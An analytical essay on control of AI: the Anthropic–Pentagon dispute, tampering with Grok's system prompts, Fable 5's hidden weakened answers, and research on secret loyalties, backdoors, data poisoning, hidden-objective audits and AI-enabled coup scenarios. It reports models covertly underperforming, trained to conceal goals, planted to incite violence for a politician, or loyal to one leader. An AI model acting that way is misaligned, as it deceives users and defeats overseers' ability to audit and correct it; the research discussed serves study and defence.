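The best argument for the Pentagon applies even if Anthropic means no harm. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war should stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. A supplier that can withhold critical technology or attach conditions to it creates a risk in an operation. A commander under attack can't wait for a supplier to approve an exception to its limits, yet Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time if it needed one.

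Company rules are also a strange way to govern an army. Voters can't remove Amodei, and Anthropic can rewrite its policies without asking them. If every supplier set its own limits, what American forces could do would depend on whose model they were using. Congress and the courts are already responsible for restraining the military.

Anthropic's best argument is that a supplier who declines to sell something hasn't taken over the decision, because the Pentagon can buy from someone else or build its own model. Amodei explicitly accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and Anthropic had not tried to stop any particular operation. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, but Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection.

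Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons is also partly a judgement about its product. Anthropic knows a lot about how its model fails, and it can say the model is unfit for a use without claiming authority over military decisions, just as an engineer can say that a bridge won't carry tanks. The Pentagon may know more about the battlefield and accept a risk that Anthropic wouldn't, which is a reason for the two to test the model together, as Anthropic offered to do.

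The objection that nobody elected Anthropic seems stronger against the surveillance limit, which is more plainly political. But officials are accountable only if journalists, opponents and ordinary voters can criticise them safely, and mass surveillance can make that harder. The Pentagon's argument also depends on trusting the same officials who would be tempted to abuse surveillance. A president can replace a general who objects but can't dismiss the head of a supplier, so a limit held outside the chain of command has some value, particularly if a leader ever wanted military AI loyal to him alone.

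A written ban isn't worth much when the supplier can't see what the customer is doing. It gives a department's lawyers a reason to say no and a whistleblower a specific term to cite, but it doesn't stop a determined official working in secret. A law that applied to every agency and supplier would be better and would answer the complaint about unelected executives, but Amodei argued that no adequate law yet existed.

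Both arguments are good within limits, and they mostly don't conflict, because the government should be able to choose what it buys while companies choose what they sell. The Pentagon's argument supports removing Claude from military systems, but it gives no reason to ban Claude from the Treasury or to stop a company that makes tank parts from using it for payroll.

The penalty also matters for other developers. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials warned that companies will be reluctant to adopt safeguards if the Pentagon can blacklist them for any safeguard it dislikes.

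### What the other suppliers changed

Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that the department had many other vendors, and that none of them had raised Anthropic's concerns or would ever have a veto. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater".

OpenAI describes its terms differently. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company said in July that its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. As described, these limits are at least as broad as the two Anthropic wanted. The Pentagon may have accepted from OpenAI what it had refused from Anthropic, which would fit Judge Lin's finding that it was punishing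 Anthropic for speaking out. Or the detailed wording of OpenAI's contracts may allow the Pentagon more uses. OpenAI's summary doesn't show which explanation is right, since a ban on "mass domestic surveillance" could cover only surveillance that is already illegal.

When there are several suppliers, one supplier's refusal does little to block a use because the buyer needs only one of them to agree. If five capable developers each independently had an 80% chance of refusing some dangerous use, the chance that all five would refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, compared with 80% if there were only one developer.

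In practice, developers don't decide independently. Seeing Anthropic punished may make the others more willing to agree to the Pentagon's terms. But employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and staff at several companies might refuse together. Open-weight models further weaken refusals, because a department with its own chips can download one and use it without anyone's permission. A supplier's limits can restrain a government only while access to good models is fairly concentrated, so spreading access more widely weakens that restraint.

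Another danger of having only one supplier is that a government that took control of it would control every capable model in the country, including those that its critics, the courts and the press relied on. With five suppliers, the government would have to take over all five to gain the same control. Having several suppliers also protects the public from the suppliers themselves, since no company can force the army to accept its terms if the army can buy elsewhere.

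The number of suppliers also affects whether a government is more likely to exclude a company that refuses its demands or compel it to comply. Exclusion is easier when the government has good alternatives, and without them it has more reason to use compulsion. Hegseth threatened both in February, when he had other vendors but the military still depended on Claude for confidential work.

### Weights against legal authority

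Anthropic never signed the Pentagon's terms. Its control of the weights helped it refuse, because the Pentagon couldn't get the next Claude model without the company's cooperation. Hegseth threatened to compel that cooperation under the Defense Production Act, but the government is not known to have invoked the act against Anthropic.

The government won control over where Claude could be used. For a month, that control covered almost the whole federal government, because agencies obeyed the president's order before anyone had tested whether it was legal. Judges, who like the government had no chips or models, then decided the outcome. They restored Anthropic's access to civilian agencies but let the Pentagon keep the company out of defence work.

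Anthropic gained bargaining power when it had a capable model that the government couldn't easily buy elsewhere. On 17 April, nine days after the appeals court left the Pentagon's label in place, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. By 1 December, eligible public-sector security teams could use Mythos 5.2 in Amazon's cloud for the US government, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Approved customers there could also use it for work covered by US arms export rules. But Anthropic was still subject to government orders, as the export control order of 12 June had shown.

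That order required Anthropic to stop providing a model, which the company could do in an afternoon. Anthropic had refused the February ultimatum, which required it to provide a model on terms it opposed. Governments generally find it easier to forbid something than to make unwilling experts do it well. The American government is increasingly using its power to exclude suppliers, and *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026) describes new restrictions on the Chinese developer DeepSeek as part of this trend.

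If one company's model were far ahead of all the others, excluding that company would deprive the state of the best AI, so the state would have a much stronger reason to use the Defense Production Act instead. The government did not carry out its February threat to use the Act, so Anthropic's lawsuits did not test whether the Act can force a developer to remove limits from its model.

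## Grok and control over how a model behaves

A developer that lets everyone use its model still decides how the model responds. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, offered its chatbot Grok to users of his social network X. During 2025, a few people at xAI changed Grok's responses about Musk, South Africa and American politics without affecting who could use it.

### How developers set a model's behaviour

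The deepest changes come from training. After pre-training, a developer shows the model examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning, in which people or another AI system grade the model's answers. If the graders favour answers that flatter the company's owner, the model learns to flatter the owner. Outsiders almost never see the examples or the grades, even if they can download the weights.

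Some developers also write down how their model should behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in Claude's constitution. These documents guide training and set out whose instructions take priority when the developer, a business customer and a user want different things. Both companies publish theirs, so anyone can criticise the rules. Outsiders can test whether a model follows the published rules, but they can't see whether the company trained it on them.

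The quickest way to change how a model behaves is to edit its system prompt, which is text that the developer or a business customer puts before every conversation. Users don't normally see it. A developer can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model, and the new version affects everyone at once. Outsiders can read a system prompt if the developer publishes it or if the model repeats it on request, as Grok 4 did in July 2025.

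### Two unauthorised changes

In February 2025, users of X found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. They could find it because xAI let users read the prompt. According to Nolan's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an xAI employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone. He said that Musk was not involved, that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out, and that the system was therefore working as it should.

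Babuschkin had a point about openness, since it did expose the change quickly. But one employee had still been able to change what Grok told all its users about the company's owner.

It happened again on 14 May, when Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Grok posted these answers publicly on X, so this time people could see the problem without inspecting a prompt. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the change bypassed xAI's review process. The company promised to publish its system prompts, stop staff from changing them without a review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

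xAI did not reveal who had made the change or how, as *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out. This matters because a review by managers can stop a junior engineer but probably not the owner. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that people had asked almost since Grok's launch whether Musk or his lieutenants meddled with its answers for political reasons. xAI's account gave outsiders no way to find out.

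### Musk's own changes

Musk asked for the next changes in public. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing violence in America tends to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. By 6 July, Grok's system prompt encouraged politically incorrect answers. The prompt also instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025).

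Within days, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the prompt, but on 15 July it restored an earlier one that again allowed politically incorrect answers.

xAI blamed the Hitler posts partly on a line telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line was not in the history of xAI's published prompts, which staff updated by hand. xAI had apparently used an unpublished instruction only two months after promising to publish its prompts.

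To measure the effect of the changes, New York Times reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from the University of Chicago's polling organisation under system prompts xAI had used at different times. This isolated the effect of the prompts, though only of those the reporters had. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given its May prompt, but named the left when given its July prompt.

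By 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right, mostly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The prompts therefore gave Musk a lot of influence over Grok's politics but not precise control. A business version of Grok, which ran without these prompts, gave much more neutral answers.

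Musk could also change a single answer that annoyed him. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, which Musk has long worried about, as WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports.

### Grok 4 looks up its owner's opinion

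xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and users soon noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before giving its own. Willison paid $22.50 for a month's access and reproduced this at the first attempt. He asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and told it to answer in one word. The summary of its reasoning showed a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, and then it answered "Israel". Another user who asked the same question saw Grok search for its own past statements and answer "Palestine". When Willison asked which side one *should* support, Grok wrote a long comparison instead.

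The system prompt that Grok gave Willison had no instruction to consult Musk. Willison guessed that Grok consulted Musk's views when asked for its opinion because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It added a line to the prompt telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

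Publishing the prompt could not have revealed this behaviour, because the prompt didn't cause it. Willison and others found it because Grok displayed its searches. If xAI had hidden the searches, users would have seen only a one-word answer that matched Musk's view.

### Claude Fable 5's hidden restriction

Anthropic did something similar in June 2026, though it affected the quality of a model's help rather than its politics. It had Fable 5 give weaker answers, without telling the user, when the model detected a request about frontier AI development, such as how to build the infrastructure for training large models. *Behold Mythos!* lists the methods Anthropic named, which included changing the prompt and using steering vectors, patterns added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction.

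Anthropic's launch announcement described the filters for hacking, biology and distillation but not this restriction. Readers found it in a paragraph of the 319-page system card. Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) that the company expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After a day of furious criticism, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the restriction visible.

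*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* opposes the policy but gives an argument for secrecy. People who try to get past a filter often send many slightly different requests and learn from each refusal, which they can't do if they can't tell when the filter has acted. But innocent users can't report a mistake they can't see, and the company could quietly extend the restriction to other subjects. The policy also held back Anthropic's competitors, so users had a reason to doubt that it was only about safety.

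Anthropic disclosed the restriction, though not prominently. If it had said nothing, users might never have noticed, because a deliberately weak answer looks like an ordinary bad one. Grok's remarks about South Africa, by contrast, were obvious to anyone who read them.

### Singular and secret loyalty

Researchers have named two extreme ways a model can favour someone. A model has a singular loyalty if it obeys one person or small group above the law and the institution it serves, whether or not others know. It has a secret loyalty if somebody has intentionally made it advance a particular party's interests without disclosing this to its users or auditors. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* calls that party the principal, which could be a government, a company or one of its executives.

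An AI system can also be secretly loyal to one person. For example, military robots might obey the president even when the orders violate the constitution, while the generals who bought them believe they would refuse. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, said on the podcast AXRP that current law might allow robots that simply follow the head of state's orders. Such loyalties could help a leader seize power with fewer people willing to take part.

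Grok 4's searches fit only part of this description. Any user could see them, and if xAI's account is true, nobody intended them. But they show how a model might defer to a particular person without being told to.

The owner of a company could use its ordinary training process to give a model an open singular loyalty. The specification would put one person's instructions above everyone else's, and staff would train the model to follow it. The staff would have to know about the loyalty, and some might refuse.

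Giving a model a secret loyalty takes fewer people. Someone with access to training could add examples that favour the principal in certain situations, or change how the graders reward such answers. An outsider might plant text on websites that developers collect for training. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites an experiment in which 250 planted documents were enough to give models of up to 13 billion weights a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off.

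Secret loyalties also vary in breadth. A model with a narrow loyalty may take one fixed action after one trigger, while a model with a broad one would look for chances to help its principal in every conversation and decide for itself what to do. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the awareness and intelligence for the broad kind but may gain them soon.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that public scrutiny, market pressure and governance may deal with open loyalties, but that secret ones need technical solutions. The claim about open loyalties is plausible for a chatbot, since customers who dislike Grok's politics can use Claude. It is much less convincing for an army's robots, because soldiers and citizens can't switch suppliers when the president has chosen a model that obeys the president.

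### Can auditors find a hidden goal?

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, published in March 2025. They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the AI systems that grade answers during training. First they trained it on invented documents about reward models' supposed quirks, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these quirks, and it also exploited others that it had only seen described in the documents. They also trained it not to reveal its goal.

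Four teams who didn't know the goal then investigated the model. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) also counts three successes out of four. Four teams are too few to rule out differences in skill, but the result suggests that access matters a great deal.

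The experiment doesn't show which kind of access mattered. The successful teams studied the model's internal activity, tried to provoke revealing answers and searched the training data. Because that data included documents about the graders' quirks, a search could lead almost straight to the goal. A careful saboteur would not leave such documents behind.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent to run far more audits. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

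With conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second AI system write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. Tools that examined a model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse than conversation alone on models given the stronger training against confessing. Across all tools, the agent succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest quarter of models.

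*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, likewise reports that current tools for examining a model's internals give auditing agents no clear gains. The agent in AuditBench could not see any training data, so access to that data may have helped the successful teams in 2025 more than access to the weights did.

An experiment on secret loyalty supports this. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small open-weight models to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views that would benefit this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently, in about 70% of conversations. They did so in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

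Auditors who could only question the models tried five techniques. They never detected the behaviour without knowing the politician's name, even when they knew which kind of user triggered it. When they knew the name, they detected it in at most 17% of attempts with any one technique.

Guessing the beneficiary's name would take a lot of work. Lamerton and Roger suggest about 20 automated conversations for each combination of a possible beneficiary and a possible trigger. With 500 beneficiaries and 200 triggers, that is two million conversations. Some models that had not been trained to be loyal gave answers that looked loyal when auditors pushed them hard enough, so an auditor would have to compare each result with one from a normal model.

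Reading the training data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI system rate how worrying 100 randomly chosen training conversations were. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were poisoned. When only about 3% was poisoned, one of the three with the worst rating was, which would still be enough to start an investigation.

This method would miss a more careful attack. If one conversation in 10,000 were poisoned, a sample of 100 would have only about a 1% chance of including a poisoned one. Other research cited by *A research agenda for secret loyalties* suggests that innocent-looking training data can pass on a trait. The experiments also use behaviours that researchers planted with narrow training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results vary with how the researchers trained the model and may not carry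 over to behaviours that arise naturally.

Still, these experiments suggest that auditors should ask for the training data as well as access to the model. The company may not want to share the data because it is commercially valuable, and an insider who had tampered with it would also have a reason to keep auditors from seeing it.

### Which checks could the people in charge remove?

Each check below could make it harder to misuse control over a model's behaviour, but most depend on the people they are meant to restrain.

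| Check | What it could reveal or prevent | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Published specification | Open favouritism, or behaviour that contradicts the rules | The developer's leaders, by rewriting it or privately training for something else |
| Published system prompts | Instructions like the one in February 2025 | The developer, by leaving some out |
| Log of changes | Who altered the model or prompt, and when | Whoever runs the log, unless an outsider keeps a copy |
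| Outside audit | Some hidden behaviour, especially if auditors see the training data | The developer, unless a law or contract guarantees access |
| Training to refuse illegitimate orders | The model's help with a seizure of power | Anyone who can retrain the model |

Publishing prompts takes little effort, and it has already exposed one abuse. Willison suggested that xAI's public record should update automatically whenever a new prompt goes into use, so that staff could not forget or omit anything. But someone outside the company would still have to confirm that the published prompt was the one in use. Publishing prompts also does nothing about a loyalty that a model learns in training.

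A log of changes to Grok would have been useful in May 2025, when the public never learned who had changed it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logs that nobody can secretly edit and strict limits on who can access the training systems. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* would apply those limits to executives too. That is essential at a company like xAI, where requiring a colleague's approval would restrain an engineer, but the owner could replace a colleague who refused. If an outside body kept a copy of the log, the owner could still order a change but would find it harder to deny.

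Auditors have to know that the model they tested is the one people are using. They could keep a digital fingerprint of its weights and prompts to compare with later versions, but they would need continuing access. The tools that monitor a model can also be corrupted. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to put a backdoor into a safety filter. A company's own filter is therefore poor protection against an insider who can tamper with both the filter and the model. For this reason, the agenda recommends that governments get their testing tools from someone other than the model's developer and buy from more than one developer.

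Training a model to refuse illegitimate orders is the only one of these checks that can stop an order without a person stepping in. Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. This rule could help when outsiders can't see what a customer is doing, as with the Pentagon's copy of Claude. But the model may misjudge which orders are legitimate, especially in an emergency, when it may have only one side's account.

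A government could also pressure developers to leave such refusals out. After the September ruling against Anthropic, a developer that wanted military contracts might offer a version that refuses less.

The company's leaders could order the same thing for their own use. Retraining a model to drop its refusals would take less work than building a new one, and a handful of engineers might be enough. But it would still take some time and computing power, and it would normally leave records. The refusals therefore offer more protection if outsiders can see those records.

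## How control of AI could let a small group take power

An AI model that obeys one person is far more dangerous when used in an army than when used as a chatbot. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a country, including an established democracy. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to try.

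### Why taking power has needed so many people

A coup is an illegal seizure of power over a state. In a military coup, officers take over by force or the threat of it. In an executive coup, a head of state gradually removes the checks on their own power, for example by filling the courts with loyalists. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but very few of them were in mature democracies.

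Both kinds depend on other people's cooperation. In AXRP's *46* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson explains military coups with a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so most of them try to join whichever side will win. The plotters therefore capture the radio station and announce that the army supports them. If nobody contradicts them, the announcement becomes true. A tenth of the army can beat the rest this way, as long as the other soldiers don't know that their colleagues also oppose the coup.

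A small group that seizes power still needs people to run the country. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can delay or leak an order, and workers can strike. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana after which the officers handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with how they governed.

Forethought argues that AI could remove this need for cooperation:

1. A ruler needs soldiers, officials and workers, and their ability to refuse limits what the ruler can do.
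2. AI systems and robots will eventually be able to do these people's jobs.
3. Armies, governments and companies will adopt them for fear of falling behind their rivals.
4. Whoever decides how the systems behave could make them obey one person.
5. That person could then command enough force to take over a state, and enough labour to run it, without persuading anybody.

The argument depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design and political strategy, and on robots that can replace soldiers. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, which mass production could bring below $1.

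The fourth step is the easiest to doubt, because many people would object to an army of robots that obeyed only the president. Forethought expects such objections but thinks they could fail. In one of its scenarios, an army buys robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order. Automating part of the army could be enough for a coup, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

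### How many AI workers could one project run?

Forethought estimates that by 2030 one AI project could have the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion human workers. The calculation is short:

copies = operations per second available ÷ operations per second needed by one worker

equivalent human workers = copies × (8,760 ÷ 1,800)

The second line adjusts for working hours, because an AI system can work all 8,760 hours a year, while the average American works about 1,800. Forethought assumes that AI will be as efficient as the human brain, which it puts at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. The ends of its estimate imply a project with about 10²³ operations per second, or 50 million H100-equivalents running at full speed. That is two and a half times the combined computing power of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

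The same method also works for a fleet that already exists. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. At 40% of their rated speed, they would perform about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations per second.

| Operations per second for one worker | Copies | Equivalent human workers |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 140 million | 670 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 1.4 million | 6.7 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 14,000 | 67,000 |

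About 20 million people work full-time in research and development worldwide. On the middle assumption, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have done a third as much work as all of them combined.

The range is very wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain's work takes. The calculation also gives every chip to AI workers, leaving none for training or customers, and ignores limits on memory. It treats all work as thinking, though more minds wouldn't speed up many experiments and factories. On the other hand, it leaves out any advantage the AI workers have in skill. A project could also run fewer copies at higher speed. A copy that thinks ten times as fast as a person and never stops does 30 eight-hour days of thinking every day.

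The calculation is still useful because it shows how much depends on compute. On the middle assumption, someone with the world's best model and 32 H100s, the number Hyperstack used for Kimi K3, could run about 25 copies. Those copies would do the work of about 120 people, enough for a good-sized company but far fewer than an army.

### From an AI workforce to Project Prometheus

Forethought names three things that would make a coup more likely: AI loyal only to one person, AI with a secret loyalty, and exclusive access. Exclusive access means a few people can use AI much better than everyone else's at tasks like hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design.

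A small group can gain exclusive access to advanced AI if few projects develop it or if a few people control access within a project. Only a few organisations develop frontier AI, and there may be fewer if costs keep rising or a government merges them. The first project to build AI that does research better than people might also improve it so fast that no other project can catch up. Within a project, the chief executive or a senior official could restrict the newest model to a small circle, perhaps by arguing that it is too dangerous to share. The leaders could also replace employees with AI, leaving fewer people who know what the project is doing.

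Forethought illustrates this with a fictional story. In 2030 the US government puts frontier AI development and compute under one authority, Project Prometheus, and gives its head, Nathan Reeves, very broad powers. Once the project's AI can improve itself, Reeves replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He also has an AI adviser that nobody else can use.

Reeves fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, and the adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to Reeves. His AI workers build in this loyalty, and each generation passes it on to the next. Outside testers don't detect it because the project is so far ahead of them. The army then adopts drones, tanks and communication networks that are loyal to Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares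 himself head of state.

Reeves doesn't start out wanting to be a dictator, so choosing a well-meaning person to run the project wouldn't be enough. The best time to stop him is when he replaces the researchers, because until then he would need many of them to help with the hidden loyalty or overlook it.

### What each kind of power grab requires

The three risk factors need different combinations of compute, model access and decision authority.

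| Risk factor | Compute | Model access | Decision authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | Enough to run the institution's AI, whoever owns the chips | Other people may have equally good models | Power to choose whom the AI obeys and to deploy it in the army or government |
| Secret loyalty | Enough to train or alter the model | Outsiders without equally good AI will find the loyalty harder to detect | Hidden control over training, while an army or government decides to deploy the model |
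| Exclusive access | Enough to run a huge number of copies | Other people must lack a comparable model | Power to keep others out and to use the model without refusals |

Davidson thinks singular loyalty could be enough by itself to let someone take power. A president wouldn't need a brilliant AI strategist to see why robots that obey him would be useful. He could buy them through the normal process, punish officials who object, and argue in public that soldiers already answer to the commander-in-chief. Davidson thinks the US Constitution was clearly meant to limit a president's control of the army, but it wasn't written with robots in mind. The president wouldn't need to own any chips or have a better model than his opponents.

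Davidson finds it "a lot less clear" that exclusive access alone would be enough to take power. Its holder could try to hack the army's robots, which would be easier if one project's AI had designed most of them and they shared flaws. The holder could also secretly build an army. In another of Forethought's stories, a company automates all its work and fills its factories with robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots make thousands of tiny drones to attack officials. Hacking an army or building one would require AI far better than everyone else's. Davidson thinks the most obvious use of exclusive access would be to get advice on putting loyal AI into the army, and that plan would rely on singular or secret loyalty.

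Unlike a president, the head of an AI company has the best model before anybody else but no public excuse for making the army's robots obey a private citizen. The robots' loyalty to the leader would therefore have to be secret, which is technically much harder. A general-purpose model wouldn't fly the drones itself, so the company would have to get the loyalty into hundreds of specialised systems that military contractors review. Davidson thinks this might be impossible.

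Control of compute is not enough for a small group to take power. SpaceX can take back the chips it rents to Anthropic, but that wouldn't let it use Claude against anybody. Access to a restricted model isn't enough either without the chips to run many copies. Authority over decisions comes closest to being enough, but only after an army has automated enough of its force. Before then, people can refuse orders, as OpenAI's staff showed when they overturned their board's decision.

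### How people could lose power without a coup

Hadshar's problem profile, *Extreme power concentration*, adds a slower route in which nobody has to break the law. Governments have selfish reasons to look after their people, because healthy and educated workers pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, governments would lose those reasons. Elections might continue, but citizens could no longer put pressure on governments by threatening to strike or stop paying tax.

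*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, summarises a similar argument by Kulveit and colleagues, who call the process gradual disempowerment. The paper compares this process to the resource curse, in which governments that live on oil money tend to neglect their citizens. The writer Luke Drago calls the AI version the "intelligence curse".

*Position* exaggerates when it describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. Saudi citizens are fairly well off by world standards, but they can't vote out their king. This suggests that people could become richer and still lose their say in government. Norway also has a lot of oil but remains a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. So a country that enters the age of AI with good institutions may keep them for a long time.

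Competition between AI developers would do little to prevent this loss of leverage. If twenty companies compete to sell AI workers, those workers become cheaper and human wages may fall faster. Consumers would benefit from the low prices, and anyone could use a good model. But competition wouldn't increase a government's need for its citizens' labour. About half of the world's output, or roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, so a lot of income could move to the owners of chips, robots and companies.

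One developer could also grow much richer than everyone else without seizing anything. If it started with 1% of the world's resources and doubled them every year while everyone else's grew by 3%, it would have 99% after about 14 years. According to the profile, this growth would probably not be this easy to sustain, since rivals can copy the technology and the developer needs to trade with the rest of the world.

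In the profile's own story, which involves no coup, a council of officials and AI executives controls hundreds of millions of AI workers by 2032, and AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. When the president tries to block a merger between two of these companies, the council's economic models predict a collapse and the attempt fails. The council's systems all run on technology from one of the two companies and quietly favour that company. Citizens who ask their AI advisers about the merger hear it defended, and the same two companies make those advisers.

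Authority over decisions matters most here, especially the difference between formal and real authority. Voters keep the formal right to choose a government, while the people who supply its money, labour and advice gain real authority over what it does. Ownership of compute matters too, because chip owners would receive much of the income that workers lose. Access to models matters least, because a good model can help a citizen write a petition but doesn't give the government a reason to consider it.

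The evidence for this route is mostly historical analogy, and people who lose economic value don't always lose political power. Pensioners do little paid work in most rich democracies, yet politicians court them because they vote. They may be safer than a whole population without work would be, because their children and neighbours still have jobs and expect to retire. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that handing decisions to AI doesn't permanently disempower people as long as they can realistically take the decisions back.

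### Would anything stop a coup?

The plotters' opponents may also have powerful AI, but Davidson argues that this doesn't help much against singular loyalty. A legislature's AI could write excellent legal arguments, but nobody could install it on robots that the president controls. This argument is convincing once the army is automated. Before then, good AI could help opponents notice the plan and organise against it.

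Having several rivals is a better defence against exclusive access. In late 2026 three American companies had models of similar quality, and the best open-weight models were only months behind. At the rate of progress METR has measured, a six-month lead roughly triples the length of the tasks a model can complete, which is valuable but hardly enough to overpower a state. The lead could become much larger if one developer automated its research first and kept the results secret. Unlike the danger from singular loyalty, the danger from exclusive access therefore depends heavily on how fast AI-driven research speeds up.

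Coups also need legitimacy, or at least people willing to go along with them. Davidson accepts that plotters have failed in the past because they lacked this support, but he expects a president with a robot army to show as little force as possible to keep the government looking legitimate. The president might send protesters home without shooting anyone and replace officials one at a time. Public anger would matter less once robots did the policing and AI did the work. This argument assumes a lot of automation, since a leader with loyal drones but human power-plant workers, tax collectors and truck drivers could still face a general strike.

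An AI might not obey the group that tries to use it to take power. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because the AI could break the law and undermine the regime while automation leaves many citizens unemployed and angry. *Extreme power concentration* notes that fear of misalignment could deter people from attempting a coup.

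Davidson argues that the most worrying misaligned AI is one that seems obedient. A president who trusted it would stage a coup and then lose power to the AI, which is no better for anyone else. He also expects people to be able to build secret loyalties into AI before AI can reliably hide goals of its own, since the people training the model can teach it to pass particular tests. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that the head of an AI company already has a comfortable life and might not risk it if there were even a 5% chance that the AI was disloyal. Davidson conceded that this fear would make companies hesitate, because a company planning a coup would need to push its AI into the army faster than it otherwise would.

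Better detection would mainly help against secret loyalties, since it would not stop a president who openly announces that the robots obey him. Someone could keep a copy of a model and find a secret loyalty five years later with new methods, so a plotter would have to destroy old weights and training records to keep it hidden. Lamerton and Roger found that reading the training data exposed planted loyalties far better than questioning the model did. Forethought warns that a project with a large technical lead could hide a loyalty from everyone else's tests.

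Events in 2026 exposed two weaknesses in Forethought's account. It warns against exclusive access but also recommends giving strong hacking abilities first to people who secure critical systems, which is close to what Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. It also doesn't specify how many organisations must have a model, or how independent of the developer they must be, before access stops being exclusive. Four organisations whose access the developer doesn't control would be a stronger check on it than forty partners that it chooses and can cut off.

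Forethought also counts on contracts to restrain governments, since a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms on its own. But a government can exclude a supplier whose terms it dislikes, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, and the supplier may be unable to check whether the government follows the contract.

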